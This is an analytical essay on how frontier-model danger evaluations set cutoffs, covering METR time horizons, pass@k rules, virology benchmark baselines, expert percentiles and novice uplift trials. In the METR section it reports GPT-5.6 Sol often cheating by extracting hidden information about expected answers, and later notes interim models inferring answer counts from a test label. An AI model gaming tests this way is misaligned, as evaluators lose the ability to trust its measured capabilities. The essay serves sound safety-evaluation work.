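METR estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, rather than reporting a single pass rate. It first times skilled professionals on most of the tasks. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Both horizons measure how long the work takes humans, and the model usually finishes much faster.

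*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quoted METR figures when GPT-5 came out that put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon to less than a fifth of its length.

The shape of the curve makes it possible to work out what other levels would give. With p for the chance of success, t for the task length and H for the 50% horizon, the curve is

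ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

GPT-5's two horizons give b a value of about 0.81. That implies a horizon of about half a minute at 99% reliability and about 34 hours at 10%. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But evaluators do use levels as low as 10%. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends reading off the difficulty at which the success rate crosses a preset level, and gives 10% as its example. A level like that should matter to someone who can easily retry and check the results, while someone who needs each of many steps to work the first time should care about 80% or more.

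The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can shift the horizon a lot.

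METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them matters less for tracking progress. A cutoff that moves with human performance can give a different growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defined the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

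For 2026 models, the uncertainty is larger than the effect of most of these choices. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on its earlier set of tasks are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not Critical for AI self-improvement.

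Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the trick works only inside the test. When testing for danger, evaluators should ask whether a real attacker could use the same trick. On ExploitBench, Astra once failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but remembered another and used it to gain control of the program. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, while ExploitGym, a similar test, gives credit only if the model uses the intended flaw. The other flaw would be just as useful to an attacker if the real target also had it.

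### One task, most tasks or all of them

Evaluators face the same choice when they combine tasks. In a hypothetical test of five tasks, a model has a 30% chance of succeeding at each, and every attempt is independent. The table shows its chance of passing the whole test under different rules.

| Tasks the model must solve | One attempt at each | Ten attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | almost 100% |
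| At least three | 16% | almost 100% |
| All five | 0.2% | 87% |

The rules for attempts and tasks have to be set together, because extra attempts make a strict task requirement easier to meet. Passing all five tasks with ten attempts at each is about as easy as passing any one of them with a single attempt.

Irregular's method offers a sensible way to choose between "any" and "all". An attacker can often reach the same goal by several routes, each requiring a set of abilities, so a model poses the risk if it has all the abilities that any one route requires. Skill at writing deceptive messages, for instance, is not enough for a fully autonomous attack on a large company's network. An average over tasks is a poor substitute for either "any" or "all", because a high score on one stage of a route can hide a complete inability at another.

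SRE-Bench counts a file as solved only if the model meets all six objectives, which lowers the scores considerably. At maximum effort, Sol met 83.9% of the individual objectives but fully solved only 55.8% of the files in a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Cyber solved slightly more files than Sol (56.8%) but met slightly fewer objectives (83.1%), so the rule can also reverse a ranking.

Anthropic's ten-case biology test has one of the strictest rules. To reach even the "low concern" level, a model must meet all five criteria in all ten cases, so failing one of the 50 checks keeps it below that level. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria in one case and met two of the criteria in all ten cases, so it passed at least 23 checks. Its score is therefore 10% counting cases and at least 46% counting checks, and under Anthropic's rule it does not reach "low concern".

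Anthropic's doubts about the grading program matter much more under such a rule. Suppose a model made no mistakes, but the program had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each check. The model would miss the "low concern" level about 40% of the time, because its chance of passing all 50 checks is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the chance of wrongly failing each check were 5%, the model would miss the level 92% of the time. The opposite error matters less, because one wrongly accepted answer can't get a model to the level if it fails other checks. So unless the grading is almost perfect, the rule makes misses likely and gives little protection.

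It is also unclear why a model should have to succeed in all ten cases to count as dangerous. That rule would make sense if the cases were ten stages of one project, but if they are ten examples of the same skill, a model that succeeds in six or seven has clearly acquired much of it. A lower requirement would be easier to defend, as would having a person check the failures that decide the result.

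Adding tasks also makes a result more precise, and repeating the same tasks can't fully substitute for this. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the larger set.

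The kind of task matters too. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One of the new tasks required models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When every attempt fails, pass@k is zero for any k up to the number of attempts. A test limited to tasks that a program can grade would leave out such weaknesses and favour the tasks on which repeated attempts help most.

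### What should fix the number of attempts

People may disagree about how cautious to be, but four facts about the attackers and the task go a long way towards fixing k.

Cost limits the number of attempts (k) that someone can realistically make. In the public version of SRE-Bench, where Spence and colleagues limited each run to 500 steps and six hours, an attempt cost $13.50 on average with Astra and $42.50 with Sol. At those prices, $1,000 would buy about 74 attempts with Astra and 23 with Sol. A k that suited last year's model may therefore be too low for a cheaper successor, even if nothing else has changed. A realistic k is much smaller for laboratory work, where one attempt can take weeks.

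How many of those attempts are useful depends on how well the attacker can check the results. If the attacker can test each one quickly and reliably, the right figure is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker has the resources to make. If the attacker can't tell good results from bad, they have to pick one blindly even after a hundred attempts, so pass@1 is closer to the truth. Most cases lie in between, and evaluators could measure them by having the model or a human tester choose one submission before grading. Spence and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for models.

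Detection can end the series early. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability d. If the attempts are independent and the attacker carries on until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who can't be caught and keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 10% risk of being caught and stopped, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 34%, and with a 50% risk it falls to about 10%. OpenAI relies partly on this effect in biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps, so it counts on refusals, blocks and bans to disrupt that help. Someone with a copy of the model's weights faces none of these. In cyber, much also depends on whether the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software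 or has to try each attack on a live system, where defenders may notice.

The risk also depends on how many people try. If a thousand people each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. For a catastrophe that needs only one success, evaluators should count everyone's attempts together. For crimes such as fraud, where the harm adds up, the expected number of successes matters more, and that is just the average success rate multiplied by the number of attempts.

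Evaluators should allow more attempts, and more varied ones, for a model that anyone can use than for the same model available only to a few vetted customers. A thousand users will try different prompts and tools, and anyone who finds a method that works can share it with the rest. Their chances of success aren't independent, though, because if the model can't do the task, all of them will fail.

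## Which people the model is compared with, and at what percentile

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and compare the results with the scores of the same 36 virologists, but they use different cutoffs. Anthropic uses the virologists' average score, 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, which it estimates is the 80th percentile for such experts. A model's score of 28% would therefore count as a sign of danger under Anthropic's cutoff but not under OpenAI's.

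### The virologists and their questions

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built the VCT with virologists who had at least a year of graduate research experience, and almost six years on average. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

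For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas where they claimed expertise and let them use the internet. Matching the questions to each person's expertise makes the baseline harder to beat, and it suits a threat in which someone can ask a different specialist about each problem. A single virologist advising on a whole project would probably score below 22.1%.

The virologists' average is low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. If a typical question had six statements and mistakes were independent, the virologists' average of 22.1% would mean that they judged about 78% of the statements correctly, and Mythos 5.1's score of 58% would mean that it judged about 91% correctly.

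Developers haven't always used this format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti showed in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that OpenAI tested its April 2025 model o3 in an easier version with one right answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When SecureBio tested both models in the strict format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier version had hidden an improvement.

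Using the easier version also made a fair comparison with the virologists impossible, because they had taken the strict one. Blind guessing is right 17% of the time on the easier version, which asks for one of six options, but less than 2% of the time on the strict version, which asks which of six statements are true. Google DeepMind also used the easier version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published no human scores beside the result. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the six chemical and biological tests in Google DeepMind's report. Gemini scored above the experts on three tests, and on the other three the difference could have been chance.

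### What "outperforms 94% of experts" means

SecureBio reported that o3 scored 43.8% on the whole VCT and outperformed 94% of the virologists, or 34 of 36. To get the 94% figure, it compared o3 with each virologist on that virologist's own questions and counted how many o3 had beaten.

SecureBio's comparison, which sets a model against each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, can give a different answer from looking up the model's overall score in a list of the virologists' scores. The virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 33.6%, appears to be better than at least 78% of the group. In SecureBio's comparison, however, it ranked only at the 75th percentile. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked at the 81st. These two results suggest that a model needs an overall score somewhere between 34% and 38% to beat 80% of virologists on their own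 questions. OpenAI's 31% cutoff is therefore more cautious than its label suggests, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have exceeded it without beating 80% of the experts.

"Percentile" can also refer to responses instead of people. In OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a model's percentile for persuasiveness is the probability that a random response from the model is rated higher than a random human response. o1 scored about 80 to 90%. If people all write equally well on average but their responses vary a lot, a model whose responses beat human ones 85% of the time would normally have a better average than every person. It would be at the 85th percentile by OpenAI's definition and the 100th by SecureBio's.

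### The models between the two cutoffs

*Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench web page that tracks VCT scores, gives rounded results for ten models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Here are the four with scores nearest to the cutoffs.

| Model | Released | VCT score | Anthropic's cutoff (22.1%) | OpenAI's cutoff (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | below | below |
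| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | above | above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% | above | too close to tell |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 28% | above | below |

These verdicts are retrospective, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report on o3. The choice also mattered only briefly, since OpenAI's models went from below both cutoffs to above both in seven months. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on the VCT questions without images. The best score more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, by which time o3 scored twice as high as the virologists.

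Current models score far above both cutoffs, so the two companies would now reach the same result on this test with either one. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% even with its refusals counted as failures. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, outperforming every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

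A change in testing software can move a model that is near a cutoff to the other side of it. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and for scores in that range they aren't, but a change of three or four points could have put GPT-4.5 above OpenAI's cutoff.

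### Typical experts, strong experts and panels

OpenAI has separate human baselines for the three other tests it uses for the High threshold in biology. The table combines figures from several of its system cards. "Typical expert" means the experts' average score on the VCT and their median (middle) score on the other tests. "Consensus" means the score of the answers experts gave most often.

| Test | People | Typical expert | 80th percentile | Consensus | Cutoff for GPT-6 Astra |
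|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 36 | 22.1% | 31% | not given | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 19 | 42% | 54% | 54% or 57% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | not given | 57% | 63% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 | not given | 36.4% | not given | 36.4% |

OpenAI's labels for these figures have changed. For the 19 scientists who looked for errors in published protocols, the o1 card gave a consensus of 57%. The *deep research system card* gave 54%, as did the GPT-5.2 card in December 2025. The Astra card calls the same 54% the 80th percentile. The GPT-5.2 card also calls 22.1% on the VCT the median, while the Astra card calls it the mean. OpenAI may have corrected a label, or two statistics may happen to have the same value. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra was compared with the scientists' consensus or their 80th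 percentile.

On the published-protocols test, the result depends on which expert sets the cutoff. Astra scored 45.37% with its refusals counted as successes, which is below the 54% cutoff but above the median scientist's 42%. A median cutoff would have put Astra above the cutoff on all four tests instead of three. With refusals counted as failures, Astra scored 41.36%, just below the median too. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, so a median cutoff could have changed the result of this test but not the verdict.

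The Astra card gives a consensus as the cutoff for only one of the four tests, the tacit-knowledge test. Using the 80th percentile there too would have greatly changed earlier results.

| Model | Score | Median (57%) | 80th percentile (63%) | Consensus (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, without web browsing | 68% | above | above | below |
| Deep research, with web browsing | 72% | above | above | below |
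| GPT-5.2, refusals as successes | 83.33% | above | above | above |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals as failures | 63.33% | above | about level | below |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals as successes | 90.00% | above | above | above |

OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025 and rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats, then the level below High. Under the 80th-percentile rule, its result on this test would already have counted as a sign of danger. That might not have changed its rating, since it scored only 28% on the published protocols, far below the median scientist.

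A model's standing against experts can also depend more on the test than on the percentile. In December 2024, OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare o1's answers to long questions with human answers, which were drawn from the three best written by experts with internet access. A version of o1 without safeguards won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy. In the same report, that version scored below the median scientist on the published protocols.

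### Why a panel is hard to beat

A panel usually does better than its individual members because their mistakes differ. On a question with four options, experts who know the answer all choose it, while those who don't may spread their votes over the three wrong ones.

Suppose a panel of experts gives its most common answer to each question and breaks ties at random. Suppose also that each expert is right 57% of the time, like the median expert on the tacit-knowledge test, and that their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the three wrong options. The panel is then right about 67% of the time with three experts, 77% with five and 84% with seven. Seven such experts would together beat OpenAI's 80% cutoff, though probably none of them would reach it alone. Real experts learn from the same books and share some misconceptions, so a real panel would need more members to gain as much.

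In OpenAI's test, the consensus answer was right on 48 of the 60 questions, and the median expert got about 34 right. A model can therefore outscore four out of five experts and still be ten questions short of the cutoff.

The VCT favours consensus in a less obvious way. SecureBio explains that each answer in its key reflects what a few virologists agreed on. Individual virologists were worse at finding that shared answer than SecureBio had expected, and the leading models were better. SecureBio attributes the models' success to their training data, which contains the written knowledge of a great many experts. If so, part of a model's lead over a single virologist comes from having something like a panel's knowledge. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the key, so the key may sometimes be wrong. Any such errors would lower the score of a model that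 answered correctly.

### How much a dozen experts can show

The 36.4% cutoff for unpublished protocols comes from 12 people, and a different 12 would almost certainly have given a different figure. The uncertainty is easy to calculate without knowing how the scores are distributed.

Each randomly chosen expert has, by definition, an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile. With 12 experts, the range from the seventh-lowest score to the highest contains that percentile about 91% of the time. It misses only if all 12 experts score below the percentile (a probability of 0.8¹², or 6.9%) or if no more than six do (1.9%). This range covers the whole upper half of the group, so the cutoff could be almost anywhere between a slightly above-average expert and the best one.

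Larger comparison groups narrow the uncertainty, but slowly. With 19 people, the range from the twelfth-lowest score to the highest contains the true value about 96% of the time. With 36 people, the range from the 25th-lowest score to the third-highest contains it about 94% of the time.

This makes Astra's result on the published protocols less certain than it looks. The median of the 19 scientists was 42% and their reported 80th percentile was 54%, so the twelfth-lowest score must lie between those figures. If Astra's 45.37% is above that score, another 19 scientists could plausibly have given a cutoff that Astra exceeded. Outsiders can't check whether it is, because OpenAI's cards give summary figures instead of each scientist's score. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the 19 scores, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

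An average can be estimated more precisely than a high percentile from the same scores. If the virologists' scores on the VCT follow a bell curve, an average of 22.1% and a 78th percentile of 30.8% imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 18% to 26% for the average and 26% to 36% for the 80th percentile. GPT-4.5's score of 28% was clearly above the virologists' average, but we can't be confident that it was below their 80th percentile.

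The mix of people recruited can also greatly change the score at a given percentile. Suppose every senior scientist on a panel scores 45% and every junior one scores 25%. If a quarter of the panel is senior, the 80th percentile is 45%. If only 15% is senior, the 80th percentile falls to 25%, while the average falls only from 30% to 28%.

When each expert answers only a few questions, luck widens the spread of their scores. Suppose that all virologists were equally good, each with a 22.1% chance of getting any question right, and that each answered ten questions (both assumptions are invented). About 61% of them would get two or fewer right and about 84% would get three or fewer, so the 80th-percentile score would be 30%. That is almost OpenAI's cutoff, yet the virologists who scored 30% or more would differ from the rest only in luck. SecureBio says that experts often answer only part of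 a test. On World Class Biology, its test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.5 beat everyone except one person, who had answered only two questions in their field.

Even if a model outperforms every expert in a random sample of 36, up to 8% of all such experts could still be better than it, at the usual 95% confidence. With a sample of 12, up to 22% could be.

Another problem with setting a cutoff at the top human score is that it tends to rise as more people take the test. If another 57 people from the same pool took Anthropic's biological sequence task, there would be an even chance that one of them would beat the best of the first 57 and raise the higher cutoff. A model could then fall below the cutoff without changing.

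### Cutoffs without people

Some tests have no human baseline. Both companies use tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts how well altered virus shells will assemble, but they set very different cutoffs.

Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with ESM-2, a free AI model trained on protein sequences and used here in its simplest form. The score is the chance that a model ranks a working shell above a non-working one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than ESM-2, which put it above the cutoff.

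OpenAI scores how closely the model's ranking of the shells matches the measured one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. ESM-2 scores 0.288. OpenAI set its cutoff at 0.600, on preliminary advice from internal and outside experts. Astra scored 0.528, below the cutoff.

If OpenAI had used Anthropic's rule, Astra would have been far above the cutoff. But the rule would have made less sense for OpenAI's test, because the models are given different help. For the comparison with ESM-2, Anthropic gives its model no example results and no protein model, so a win shows that the model's own knowledge is more useful than the free tool. OpenAI gives its model 5,000 example results and information from a protein model in the same family as ESM-2. A model with that help should beat plain ESM-2, so a higher cutoff is reasonable. It is much harder to say whether the cutoff should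 be 0.600 or 0.500, and Astra's score lies between the two.

Anyone can rerun a software baseline and get the same figure, and it doesn't depend on which people took part. It also represents a tool that attackers could already use for free. But beating a simple tool may mean very little if better ones are available.

OpenAI set the cutoffs for three other new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says that choosing them was difficult. Experts can say what score they think would matter for a real threat, which a human baseline doesn't show. But they have to guess, because nobody has seen a model with that score put to use. OpenAI reports the cutoffs and the number of experts, but not how much their answers differed. If half of them thought 0.40 was dangerous and the other half 0.80, a cutoff of 0.60 would match none of their answers.

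Such cutoffs can also change with little explanation. In April 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used a cutoff of 50% correct answers for a protein test and an 80% win rate over a free design tool for a DNA test. In September, the Astra card gave the past cutoffs for those tests as 30% and 90%, citing a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. This made the cutoff more cautious for the protein test but less cautious for the DNA test. No result changed, because the models scored below 10% on the protein test and below 20% on the DNA test. OpenAI is retiring both tests.

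The protein test also shows why a cutoff should be compared with the score from guessing. Exactly one of the five candidates was right in each question, although OpenAI didn't tell the models so. The GPT-5.5 card reported pass@4, which counts a question as passed if any of four attempts is right. A model given that information and picking one candidate at random on each attempt would pass about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), above either cutoff. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4%, so it evidently wasn't guessing this way. But OpenAI later found that some interim versions of its models had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test software.

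### Which people fit which threat

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds concern people with basic technical training. Testing such people would show what they can do without help, but their score would be nearly useless as a cutoff on the VCT. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so novices should score close to zero. Even GPT-4o, which scored 19%, would have been far above them.

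Experts are a better comparison for these thresholds because the danger is that the model replaces an expert adviser. Reed and colleagues describe expert performance as a natural line for ruling out risk, since a model that scores below it can't yet offer what an expert offers. That argument is weaker when the user is a novice, because most novices have no virologist to ask and would otherwise have no adviser at all. A model that outscores only 30% of virologists can still provide far more knowledge of virology than most novices have.

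For High and CB-1, the typical expert therefore seems a more sensible cutoff than the 80th percentile, and a consensus is the hardest choice to defend. A lone novice can't assemble a panel of specialists, so a model can be a great help without matching one. One argument for a higher percentile is that a human adviser can look at the actual experiment and ask questions. A written test doesn't measure those abilities, so a model with the same score may be less useful than the person. But the Astra card gives no reason for choosing the 80th percentile over the 60th or the 95th.

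The reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues would require a developer to justify its summary figure for the human scores, unless that figure is the average or the same statistic it reports for the model. The developer would also have to report how many people it tested, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Such details are often missing in other areas of AI testing. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that combine images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

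CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concern rare specialists and users who are already experts, so virologists with a few years of research experience are the wrong comparison group. Beating their average is little evidence that a model could replace the best. A consensus of experts would be a better baseline, because a well-funded team can hire several specialists, and the model has to add something to what they know together. OpenAI has used a consensus baseline for the lower of its two thresholds, where it is least suitable.

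Anthropic's 57 participants on the sequence task come closer to what CB-2 requires, and Dyno graded the model by the same rubric it uses for human candidates. Anthropic also kept its cutoffs on the original scores because participants had an incentive to maximise those. But Dyno has been collecting the results since 2018, so some participants must have worked without the AI tools that a specialist would use today. People with current tools would probably score higher, but the new model would then be compared partly with older models.

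Nobody has a satisfactory baseline of the very best specialists. In biology, the closest is World Class Biology, whose 96 questions SecureBio designed around knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it and beat almost everyone who took part. Yet none of the experts who reviewed Anthropic's models has rated one as equal to a world-leading expert. There are a few hundred such people, and they are busy and expensive, so a developer that wants a cutoff based on them may have to accept a group of five or ten. That is too small for a percentile to mean much, and the developer would do better to publish each person's score and show where the model falls among them.

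## Whether outscoring experts shows that a model adds danger

A model that beats every specialist on a test can make a catastrophe more likely only if someone who intends harm asks it the right questions, notices its mistakes and carries out its advice by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well novices manage this. In a real laboratory, they compared novices who had the leading models of mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. The models included o3, which had already outscored most virologists on the VCT.

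### Novices in a laboratory

The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the other 76, the researchers blocked all AI models, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using AI models. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

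Participants worked alone on five tasks and could attempt each one as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
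| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as favourable to the AI group as the one observed if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. On the core sequence, the AI group did slightly worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant when the analysis included all participants.

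Cell culture came closest to a significant difference. The second row includes 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, most of whom hadn't succeeded. Without them, the difference becomes significant. How to count dropouts is therefore a conversion choice, like how to count refusals. Hong and colleagues made another such choice when they lowered the cutoff for success in a different task to a fifth of its original level. They did this after the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

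Finer measures favoured the AI group more clearly. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that they helped at all. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered. The models probably helped a little, but the trial doesn't show that they helped more people finish.

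That is much less than one might expect from the models' test scores. One likely reason is that specialists write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones about as often as the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, which suggests that more access alone would not have helped.

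### What effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Because far fewer did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have meant a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant a rise to about 17%.

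In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper on trials of this kind, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want a trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a size fixed in advance.

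The laboratory trial meets this standard if the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold increase, but not if it is a doubling, because the interval for the core sequence ends at 2.62. The trial had 76 or 77 people per group. At the internet group's completion rate, a rough calculation gives about 45 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but about 440 for a doubling.

A fivefold cutoff seems too lenient, because a model that quadrupled the number of novices who succeed would count as harmless. How much a doubling matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would cause, so judging it requires an estimate of expected harm.

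The trial also had limits that more participants wouldn't have removed. Participants didn't have to obtain their own materials or combine the tasks into one project, so success in the trial was easier than success in reality. On the other hand, the models are now old. o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, not counting questions it refused, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Because the participants were novices, the result is also weak evidence about the trained teams that CB-2 describes.

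### The control group is a choice too

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of a control group without it. If the control group scores zero, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. But the ratio depends as much on the control group as on the model.

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind with GPT-4 in January 2024. It recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students to answer written questions. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that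 strict corrections can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results with and without them.

Anthropic set cutoffs for the ratio in a trial for the system card of Claude Opus 4, its leading model in May 2025. Graders scored plans written by the participants. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had the model averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. But with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper cutoff. Anthropic judged 2.5 too close to the lower cutoff to rule out danger and applied stronger safeguards.

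Giving the control group an older model would usually make uplift look smaller. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 20% with last year's model and 25% with the new one. The new model multiplies the success rate by 2.5 compared with the internet alone, but by only 1.25 compared with its predecessor. If each of five successive models gave an uplift of 1.25 over the one before, none would look alarming, but together they would triple the success rate. An internet-only control group would show that total increase, and it fits thresholds such as OpenAI's that are defined relative to the tools of 2021. A comparison with the previous model instead shows whether the new release changes anything.

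In the laboratory trial, neither group could ask other people for help, even by posting in a forum. Real novices can, and such help might have narrowed the gap between the groups. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend adding a third group in which the model works alone, to see whether the human contributes anything. This comparison is easy to make with written plans but much harder in a laboratory, where the model would need robots.

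They criticise the uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Anthropic's more recent published evidence relies partly on people's opinions of what they could have done without the model. In the team exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. In two similar exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

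In the same passage, graders estimated that without a model, the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce, and the work done with Claude Opus 5.5 would take 8.4. If 16 hours is two working days, the work went about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times as fast with Claude Opus 5.5. But no control group did the work without a model, so these figures rest on guesses. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such guesses. Over the eight weeks, people without AI models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that the models helped.

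Trials with real control groups are slow, and some developers now release a new model every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest estimating uplift from a model's benchmark scores, using an equation fitted to earlier trials. This is a good long-term plan, but there are too few laboratory trials to fit the equation.

### Three tests out of four

Without recent trials, developers have to reach a verdict from several imperfect tests. The rule for combining the results can matter as much as the cutoffs. Suppose four tests each flag a harmless model 10% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time, independently of one another.

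| Tests that must flag the model | Harmless model declared dangerous | Dangerous model declared dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 34% | 99.8% |
| At least two | 5% | 97% |
| At least three | 0.4% | 82% |
| All four | 0.01% | 41% |

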